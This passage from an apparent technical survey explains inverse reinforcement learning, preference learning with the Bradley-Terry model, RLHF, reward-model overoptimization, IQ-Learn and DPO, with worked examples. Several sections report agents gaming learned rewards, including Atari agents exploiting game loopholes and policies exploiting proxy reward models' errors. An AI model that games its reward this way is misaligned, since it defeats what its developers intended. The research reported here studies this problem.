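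The ranking was reversed for transfer. The researchers repeated the moved-wall and disabled-ant tests and added two harder mazes and an ant with legs twice as long, with five runs of each test. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, while those learned with PPO transferred well in all five tests, provided that SAC trained the new agent. The results were close to those with the true reward and stable across six versions of the learned reward saved at different points late in training. When PPO also trained the new agent, it did about as well as SAC only on the original moved-wall test.

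This confirms the AIRL paper's central experimental claim for the same kinds of maze and ant, using different algorithms. It also shows that good imitation does not guarantee a good reward, since the version of AIRL that copied the expert best learned the reward that transferred worst.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than the result. They prove that SAC's entropy bonus adds a term to the recovered reward that depends on the expert's policy, and so on the old dynamics. The proof assumes that the expert maximises only reward, while the learner also maximises entropy. In Fu and colleagues' theory, the expert has the same entropy bonus as the learner, and the extra term disappears. AIRL's reward for the policy, f − log π, already contains such a bonus whichever algorithm optimises it, so SAC adds a second one. The mismatch may still be real in practice, but it seems to come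 from how much entropy the learner and the expert each have rather than from a flaw in SAC itself.

In *Hybrid-AIRL*, Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026) moved AIRL from simulated physics to poker. They used a state-action reward because the state-only version needs the actual next state, which a record of past games may not provide. On six standard control tasks, AIRL eventually learned effective policies, but its rewards were less reliable. In MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill, the learned reward favoured accelerating to the right almost everywhere, and a new agent trained on it never learned to rock.

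For two-player limit Texas hold'em, they had over a million recorded decisions by strong human players. They trained one agent on the reward that AIRL inferred and another, with the same learning algorithm, on the money won or lost at the end of each hand. Over a million simulated tournaments, the AIRL agent lost to the other by an average of 0.69 big blinds per hand. Professionals consider 0.05 a sizeable margin. Their variant of AIRL, which adds a cloning term to the policy's training and noise to the actions that the discriminator sees, won by 0.10 big blinds per hand.

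The data set was awkward for any form of IRL. Players who fold do not show their cards, so the records contained no usable examples of folding, and the learner had to infer what good players value from their other actions.

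## Learning the reward from comparisons: preference-based inverse RL and RLHF

The methods described so far all learn from demonstrations, so they need someone who can perform the task. For many tasks there is no such person. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's. Steering such a robot through a backflip by hand would be hard, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and say which looks more like a backflip. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes a similar problem with robot swarms, where engineers know what the swarm should achieve but can neither write a reward for each robot nor demonstrate its part.

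Comparisons may also allow a learner to outperform its demonstrators. IRL usually looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so a learner that optimises it ends up about as good as the demonstrator. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, call this a critical flaw. Suppose a driver's three parking attempts end 60, 40 and 20 centimetres from the kerb. A learner that copies the best attempt will stop at 20 centimetres. If the driver also ranks the attempts, the learner can infer that closer is better and try for zero. The ranking doesn't prove this, since a reward that peaks at 20 centimetres fits it equally well. The learner is extrapolating, so the result depends on what kind of reward function it fits.

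### The Bradley-Terry model

To fit a reward to comparisons, a learner needs a model of how rewards affect people's answers. Almost everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B with probability

P(A ≻ B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the total reward of a trajectory and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. When the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one unit raises it to 73% and a lead of three units to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

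The formula is the maximum entropy model for an agent with only two trajectories to choose from. For the driver with three routes to work, the fitted rewards were 0 for the motorway, −1.25 for the back road and −1.95 for the scenic road, so the driver should prefer the motorway to the back road 78% of the time and to the scenic road 88% of the time.

Comparisons make the reward easier to fit because the denominator has just two terms, whereas Z in maximum entropy IRL covers every possible trajectory. The program adds up the rewards along two recorded trajectories, so fitting the reward becomes an ordinary classification problem that requires no planning or access to the environment.

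The program adjusts the reward model to minimise the negative log probability of the answers people gave:

loss = −Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the model already scores the winner two units above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner two units below. Each gradient step raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's in proportion to 1 − σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so training concentrates on the pairs the model gets wrong.

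A strict preference rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would make both options equally likely to be chosen in every comparison. Some ambiguity remains, because the loss depends only on differences between total rewards. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that many rewards maximise the likelihood equally well unless the reward of one reference option is fixed. They also give a standard justification from economics for the Bradley-Terry model. If people choose the option that seems better, but perceive each option's reward with an independent random error drawn from the Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve), their choices follow the model exactly. Real people often depart from it, and a later section covers the consequences.

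### Early work with rankings

Researchers began to train agents from rankings on small problems around 2011. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, tested this on a robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots. The robot performs one behaviour, and an expert says whether it is better than the best so far. The program then scores each trajectory with a weighted sum of its features. It fits the weights so that the better of two trajectories scores at least one point higher, with a penalty where this is impossible. It chooses the next behaviour by weighing the predicted score against novelty.

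APRIL, its successor, chooses more carefully what to show the expert. Among the weights consistent with the rankings so far, a new behaviour scores higher than the current best under some and lower under others. The algorithm looks for the new behaviour that maximises the expected score of whichever of the two the expert will pick. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy for the MountainCar task and for a simulated course of cancer treatment. The cancer problem shows why numerical rewards are awkward. Its original designers had to score the patient's death and chose −60, but it is hard to say why the score should not be −30 or −600.

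Akrour and colleagues compare their approach with IRL. Both alternate between fitting a score for trajectories and finding a policy that scores well. IRL starts from an expert trajectory assumed to be better than anything the learner will produce, whereas their approach uses only comparisons between the learner's own attempts.

Other researchers in these years ranked single actions instead. In each state, their programs tried every action, followed the current policy from there to the end and compared the outcomes, then trained a policy to predict the resulting order. People already make judgements of this kind, as when chess annotators mark moves as excellent or as blunders without saying how much better one is than another.

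*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) is the closest precursor of the later methods. Its program showed an expert two short runs from the same starting state and used Bayesian inference on the expert's preferences to work out which policy the expert had in mind. The expert in the experiments was simulated using the same Bayesian model, so we can't tell from the results how well the method works with real people.

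### Learning from pairs of video clips

Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to neural networks and to feedback from people who knew nothing about the algorithm. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves it on the rewards that the current reward model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person can prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say that they are impossible to compare, in which case the program discards the pair.
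3. The program refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

The reward model is an ensemble, usually of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. The program rescales the networks' outputs and averages them. It also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the person. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those for which the networks' predictions of the person's preference differ most.

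Christiano and colleagues made one change to the Bradley-Terry model. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the difference in reward is large, and the original model gives such mistakes almost no probability. With this change, the predicted probability never goes above 95%. If someone mislabels a pair whose rewards differ by 10, the loss for that pair is about 3 instead of 10, so the mistake distorts the learned reward less.

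They tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games, hiding the true reward from the learner and using it only to measure the results. On eight robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated answers, which always favoured the clip with the higher true reward, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward is easier to optimise because it gives credit for behaviour that usually comes before success.

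Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons for each. On Beam Rider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 simulated answers matched or nearly matched those trained on the true reward. On Breakout and Space Invaders, the agents improved a lot but never reached that level. With human answers, the agent did not get past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, the agent did better with human feedback than with the true reward. The game gives points for overtaking, which an untrained agent rarely does by chance, but the raters also rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

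The method was most useful for tasks with no existing reward. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, by answering 900 queries themselves in less than an hour. Each result with human feedback on the standard tasks comes from a single run, so these results show little about how much the outcome varies between runs or raters.

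Training an Atari agent took about five hours of human labour, worth $36 at the American minimum wage, and about $25 of computing.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. On some tasks, random questions worked better than questions chosen by disagreement. Comparing single frames gave much less information per question than comparing clips. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning to predict numerical scores. Asking questions throughout training mattered most. When all the comparisons were collected at the start, the reward model was trained only on early behaviour, and its predictions were wrong in situations the policy reached later. One Pong agent trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept the ball in play in endless identical rallies.

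### Outperforming the demonstrator

Two methods from 2019, both presented as IRL, applied the same loss to demonstrations. The first, trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX), starts with a handful of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Brown, Goo and colleagues cut them into short snippets and train a reward network to give a higher total reward to snippets from the better demonstration. Many of the resulting pairs are mislabelled because a good demonstration can contain bad moments, but a dozen demonstrations yield thousands of pairs. T-REX then freezes the reward and optimises a policy on it. The method does not require the demonstrator's actions, and it needs no human feedback while the policy trains.

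The second method, disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX), doesn't need a human ranking. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) first train a clone of the demonstrator, then make it take random actions some fraction of the time. They assume that more randomness means worse behaviour, so they can generate as many ranked trajectories as they want, and T-REX learns a reward from them. Something that becomes rarer as the noise increases, such as forward motion, is probably good, while something equally common at every noise level probably doesn't matter.

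In the main experiments, the demonstrators were partly trained agents. The two studies used different demonstrations, so the table has a separate column for each method's best demonstration.

| Atari game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration given to D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
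| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games. D-REX did so in six of seven games and on both of its simulated robots. Across the two tables of results, GAIL beat the best demonstration on only one task, the Hopper robot.

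These scores make the methods look somewhat better than they are. Both studies trained three agents per game and reported the best, which a user without the true reward could not have identified. The demonstrators were also weak. On the HalfCheetah robot, D-REX raised the score from 188 to 973. The fully trained expert in Ho and Ermon's GAIL experiments scored about 4,500, although the set-ups were not identical.

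The huge scores on Q\*bert do not reflect a good reward either. The reward that T-REX learned there correlated poorly with the true one, and the agent scored by repeatedly luring an enemy called Coily into jumping off the edge. The D-REX agent exploited a known loophole in the game. On Pong, T-REX's learned reward favored long, close games. This resembles the endless rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw when they collected comparisons only early in training. T-REX also fits its reward before the new policy exists.

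Staying alive longer raises the score in many Atari games, so Brown, Goo and Niekum also trained agents on a constant reward of +1 per step. D-REX did better than these agents on every game except Pong.

The main T-REX results used rankings based on the true scores, but the researchers also paid people online to compare videos of the demonstrations. These people agreed with the true ranking on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. With these comparisons, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. When human novices provided the demonstrations and the researchers ranked them by true score, T-REX beat the best demonstration in three of five games.

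Brown, Goo and Niekum also give a theoretical explanation of why rankings help. A demonstration by an optimal expert shows that the expert's policy is the best one, but it may not show whether the second-best policy is nearly as good or much worse. A full ranking of policies always narrows down the reward at least as much as knowing the best policy. If the reward is linear in known features, each comparison rules out part of the space of possible weights. If every comparison removed a random half of the remaining space, seven comparisons would eliminate 99% of the original space, although the researchers acknowledge that such random cuts are not available in practice.

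They also prove that a learner will outperform the demonstrator if the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return by more than 2ε/(1 − γ) plus a term for imperfect optimisation. Here ε is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, no return can exceed 100. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.01, the demonstrator has to be more than 2 points short of optimal. If it can be wrong by 0.5, the shortfall has to exceed 100 points, so the guarantee never applies.

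*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) questions D-REX's assumption that noise steadily makes behaviour worse, which may fail in more complex tasks. The assumption held approximately on all nine tasks in the original D-REX study. The 2026 paper also objects that both methods optimise a fixed reward, which may be wrong in states the demonstrations never reached.

### From robots to language models

Learning from comparisons suits language models because people find it much easier to choose the better of two summaries than to write an excellent one. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method of Christiano and colleagues to GPT-2. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020 to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and Long Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT to follow instructions in general. In that study, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT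 model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on demonstrations, which are good answers to a range of prompts. This is behavioural cloning under the name of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt along with people's preferences between them, and train a reward model on these with the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward model is usually a language model too, with an output layer that produces a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a complete answer y. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to find a policy π that maximises

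E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is normally the model from the first stage. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the answers that π produces. It is zero when the two models are the same and grows as π puts more probability on answers that π_ref would rarely give. The reward model was trained on answers that resemble the reference model's, so its scores become less reliable as π's answers become less like them. The coefficient β determines how strongly the objective penalises divergence from π_ref.

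This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, we maximise Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. With a multiplier λ for that requirement, setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β + λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers. The optimal policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by the exponentiated reward. If the reference model treated all answers as equally likely and β were 1, this would be the trajectory distribution of maximum entropy IRL. Zeng and colleagues derive the same formula from an economic model in which people maximise reward but pay a cost for departing from a default choice.

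For example, suppose a student asks for help with an email to a professor about a late assignment. The reference model writes a polite email 20% of the time and a rude one 80% of the time, and the reward model scores the polite email two points higher. The optimal policy writes the polite email 65% of the time with β = 1, 93% with β = 0.5, and 40% with β = 2. It never produces an answer that has zero probability under the reference model, however large the reward.

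Developers cannot apply the formula directly because Z(x) has too many terms to sum. Llama 3, for example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁵¹ possible ten-token answers. Developers instead search for the optimum by reinforcement learning, typically with PPO, which T-REX also uses.

### Optimising a learned reward too far

A policy that keeps improving on the reward model's score can get worse by human standards, because it learns to exploit the reward model's errors. Measuring this effect directly would require new human judgements at every stage of training, which would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model, which they treated as the "gold" standard and used to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward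 models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimised policies against the proxies. They could then score the results with the gold model as often as they liked.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the gold score to zero at the start. The gold score then follows

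R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty). The α term describes the initial gain and the β term the damage from over-optimisation. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance, the policy is no better than it was before any optimisation.

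Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well. This test makes the formula more convincing than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula cannot be right close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, presumably because it started out better. It did not exploit the proxy any more than a smaller policy did, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

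The result most relevant to the RLHF objective is that a larger KL penalty made the policy stop closer to the initial model but did not change its gold score at any given distance. The penalty therefore did no more than early stopping would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the details of their training set-up.

Random errors in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of gold score on average, so a higher proxy score would still mean a higher expected gold score. Since the gold scores did fall, the proxies must have made systematic errors that optimisation could exploit.

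It is less certain how well the curves describe optimisation against human judgement. The gold model belongs to the same GPT-3 family as the proxies, and it labelled every pair without noise or disagreement. A proxy might well differ from people in ways that it does not differ from a larger model of the same family.

Researchers still use the same experimental design, with larger models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label the comparisons, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They used information theory to derive an upper limit on performance that accounts for how much preference data the proxy learned from. The resulting law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments and held across model sizes, noise levels and ways of optimising. Developers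 also use models in place of people for some parts of ordinary training. According to Zeng and colleagues, the demonstrations for the first stage sometimes come from a large, well-trained model, and developers test the finished policy by how often human raters or a judge model prefer its answers to another model's.

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, and measures quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to human-written ones. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

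## Treating the policy as the reward: inverse soft Q-learning and DPO

A method that trains a policy directly on comparisons has no reward model, but the trained policy still implies a reward. In the maximum causal entropy model, a reward determines a soft Q-function, which determines how often the agent takes each action: π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). We can also reverse these steps, so a single network can represent both a policy and a reward. Inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn) uses this to learn from demonstrations, and direct preference optimization (DPO) uses it to learn from comparisons.

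### From values back to rewards

Rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives the inverse soft Bellman step:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Computing Q from a reward means solving a planning problem, because each value depends on the values after it, but recovering the reward from Q takes only one subtraction. Any set of numbers Q(s, a) is the optimal soft Q-function of exactly one reward, so a learner can search over Q-functions instead of rewards without ruling any reward out.

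Suppose Q is 2 for turning left at a junction and 1 for turning right, both roads lead to a state with a value of 1, and γ = 0.9. The agent turns left with probability e²/(e² + e¹) = 73%, and the rewards for turning left and right are 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Adding 3 to both Q-values leaves these probabilities unchanged but raises both rewards by 3, and the reward for each step into the junction falls by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. This is potential shaping with a potential of −3 at the junction. A policy therefore determines its reward only up to potential shaping, while a Q-function specifies one of the possible rewards.

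### IQ-Learn

GAIL and AIRL train a policy and a discriminator in turn, which makes them unstable. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from the problem that Ho and Ermon analysed: find the reward under which the expert does best compared with the best alternative policy. They write the reward in terms of Q. For any given Q, the best alternative policy is just exp(Q − V), so only Q itself remains to be found. The learner maximises

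Σ ρ_E(s, a) φ(r(s, a)) − E[V(s₀)]

where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure, r is the reward that Q implies and s₀ is the starting state. The function φ comes from the regulariser. In the robot and Atari experiments it is φ(r) = r − r²/4α, which discourages large rewards. The objective has a single peak in Q, although a neural network that represents Q may still have several peaks in its weights.

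A short calculation shows how this differs from behavioural cloning. Along the expert's trajectories, the terms V(s) − γV(s′) add up to V(s₀), just as the potentials cancelled in potential shaping. Since Q − V = log π, the objective becomes

Σ ρ_E(s, a) log π(a|s) − (1/4α) Σ ρ_E(s, a) r(s, a)²

The first term is the objective of behavioural cloning, and the second penalises large implied rewards on the expert's steps. Keeping these rewards small keeps Q(s, a) close to γV(s′), so what the network learns about a later state affects the value of the action that led there, whereas cloning treats each state separately.

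Garg and colleagues use essentially this form when the learner cannot interact with the environment. When it can, they estimate the V(s₀) term from both the learner's and the expert's trajectories, so training also covers states the expert never visited.

The IQ-Learn paper tested the interactive version of its method on simulated robots, with one expert trajectory for each. ValueDICE, one of the baselines, also learns a Q-function but trains it adversarially.

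| Task | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

IQ-Learn came close to the expert on every robot, and its lead was largest on the humanoid, where the other methods barely learned anything. With 20 demonstrations of each Atari game, it matched the expert on Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout, while GAIL and ValueDICE remained close to random play after a million steps. Without interacting with the environment, it reached expert performance on Acrobot, a classic control problem, from one trajectory.

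A single function can replace both the reward and the policy only when the agent has a short list of actions. A robot's joints can move by any amount, which prevents the program from computing V exactly, so Garg and colleagues train a separate policy network with soft actor-critic. This brings back some of the alternation that the method was meant to avoid, although the policy is trained only to follow Q.

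On Hopper, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. But Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so users cannot simply reuse them in a new environment. This problem led Fu and colleagues to make AIRL's reward depend only on the state. Garg and colleagues also describe a state-only version of their method, which does not need the expert's actions either.

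### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, make a similar substitution for comparisons between a language model's answers. They start from the optimal policy for the RLHF objective:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Since Z(x) has too many terms to sum, DPO uses the equation in the other direction. Taking logarithms gives

log π(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

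and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt x, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. Write y_w for the answer that the person preferred and y_l for the other one. Then

P(y_w ≻ y_l) = σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

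Every term on the right is a probability that a language model can compute for a given answer. The quantity r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward, and the loss is the usual one for a reward model with r̂ in place of r:

loss = −Σ log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) )

In the example of the email to a professor, the reference model wrote a polite email 20% of the time, and the optimal policy with β = 1 did so 65% of the time. The implicit rewards are log(0.65/0.2) = 1.18 for the polite email and log(0.35/0.8) = −0.82 for the rude one. The reward model had scored the polite email two points higher, and the implicit rewards preserve that gap.

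Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality. Two rewards whose difference depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Each family of such rewards contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref), provided the reference model gives every answer some probability. DPO selects that one, for which Z(x) is 1.

### How an update changes the policy

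The gradient of the loss for one comparison is

−β σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

Gradient descent moves against this gradient, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. (One step in the paper's appendix swaps the two answers.) As when training a reward model, the factor σ gives the most weight to the pairs the model gets wrong. Training usually starts from the reference model, where all implicit rewards are zero, so σ is 0.5 for every pair.

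This weighting matters a lot. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which lacks the weighting but still raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones. On the summarisation task, the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over. Training can always make a rejected answer less likely, and without the weighting it keeps doing so after the preference is clear.

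DPO needs only the probabilities of recorded answers under the two models, so the policy does not generate any text during training. Ideally, the reference is the model that generated the answers being compared. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune another model on the preferred answers and use it as the reference. This reduces, but doesn't remove, the mismatch between the reference and the model that generated the answers.

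### A reward relative to a reference

The implicit reward measures how far a policy has moved from its reference, so the same policy can imply different rewards. Consider again the driver who takes the motorway, the back road and the scenic road on 70%, 20% and 10% of days. With β = 1, three different references give these implicit rewards:

| Reference policy | Motorway | Back road | Scenic road |
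|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.74 | −0.51 | −1.20 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.34 | −0.22 | −0.92 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | −0.13 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The driver's behaviour is the same in all three rows, but the inferred rewards change with the reference. With a uniform reference, the motorway's reward is 1.25 higher than the back road's, as in the maximum entropy fit. If the driver would by default have taken the motorway half the time, the difference is only 0.56, because the default already accounts for part of the motorway's popularity. With the last reference, the driver seems to like the back road best.

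The choice of β also matters, since doubling it doubles every implicit reward in the table. Recovering a DPO-trained model's implicit rewards therefore requires the reference model and β as well as the model itself.

### The first experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and labelled pairs of continuations for 25,000 openings, so the researchers could measure each method's reward at a given KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every divergence, outperforming even PPO with access to the true reward. Both methods have the same objective, so this result suggests that PPO failed to find the optimum. It doesn't show that an implicit reward is more accurate than an explicit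 one.

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones and preferred DPO's 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, each at its best sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). DPO's results also worsened less at higher temperatures. When the same models summarised news articles, a kind of text they had not been trained on, the win rates fell to 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

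They also compared the two methods directly, and people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the prompt included conciseness as a criterion, but 47% of the time when the only criterion was how well a summary covered the important points. Rafailov and colleagues used the first prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to people's. DPO's four-point lead over 50% with that prompt is small compared with the seven-point difference between the prompts.

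For the third task, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on 170,000 dialogues that Anthropic had compiled for building helpful and harmless assistants. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers GPT-4 preferred to the chosen answers in the data. It did about as well as using a reward model to pick the best of 128 answers. The comparison with PPO is weak here, because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the base Pythia model and used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in.

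### Rewards for single tokens

DPO's derivation treats a whole answer as one action, but a language model chooses one token at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as an MDP in which only the reward is missing. The known dynamics make the inverse Bellman step easy to apply, because there is no average over possible next states to estimate.

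Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use this to derive DPO again token by token. They define Q to include the KL penalty:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′)

There is no discount factor, and V is zero once the answer has ended. The optimal policy satisfies β log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting the first equation into the second gives

β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

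The implicit reward of a token is thus its reward plus a potential-based shaping term, with the value function as the potential. When the implicit rewards are summed over a whole answer, all the values cancel except V(s₀), the value of the prompt. Both answers in a comparison start from the same prompt, so V(s₀) cancels too, just as Z(x) did, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose every polite email starts with "Dear" and every rude one with "Just", and the optimal policy differs from the reference only in how often it chooses each opening. "Dear" then has an implicit reward of 1.18, and the later words of the polite email all have zero. But the people who compared the emails may have been reacting to the last sentence. If the true reward of 2 comes at the end, the value still rises from 0.82 before "Dear" to 2 after it, a difference of 1.18. Implicit rewards for tokens therefore identify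 the choices that made a good answer more likely, but not which words people liked.

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that any language model's logits, the scores it converts into token probabilities, are the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This holds even for an untrained model with random weights, so it is less informative than it sounds. Adding a constant to all the logits at one point in a text also changes the rewards without changing the probabilities, as in the junction example.

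The same reasoning applies to demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues fit a reward to written answers by maximising the answers' probability under the RLHF-optimal policy for that reward. If we replace the reward with β log(π/π_ref), this probability becomes π(y|x), and maximising it is supervised fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model therefore also has an implicit reward relative to the model it started from.

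The token-level view also has practical uses. Beam search keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones. Rafailov and colleagues show that, with a DPO model, this amounts to searching for high reward, and they report that it clearly improved the model's answers.

They also use the choice of reference model to explain why implicit rewards often fall during training, sometimes even for preferred answers. This is easiest to see when the reference model was fine-tuned on the preferred answers until it could not make them any more likely. No other model can then give those answers a higher average log probability, so their average implicit reward cannot be positive. DPO can still fit the comparisons if the implicit rewards of the rejected answers fall further.

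A high implicit reward may also depend too much on particular words. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training on one answer changes the implicit reward of another. For each pair of tokens, one from each answer, the change includes a factor

(e_a − π) · (e_b − π′)

where π and π′ are the model's predictions at the two positions and e_a and e_b are lists with a 1 for the actual token and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the model expects either "sorry" or "apologies" at both positions, with a probability of 50% each. If both answers contain "sorry", the factor is 0.5. If one contains "sorry" and the other "apologies", it is −0.5. When the contexts are similar, an update that raises the reward of "sorry" in one email can thus lower the reward of "apologies" in another, even though the two emails mean the same.

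### Preferences about decisions

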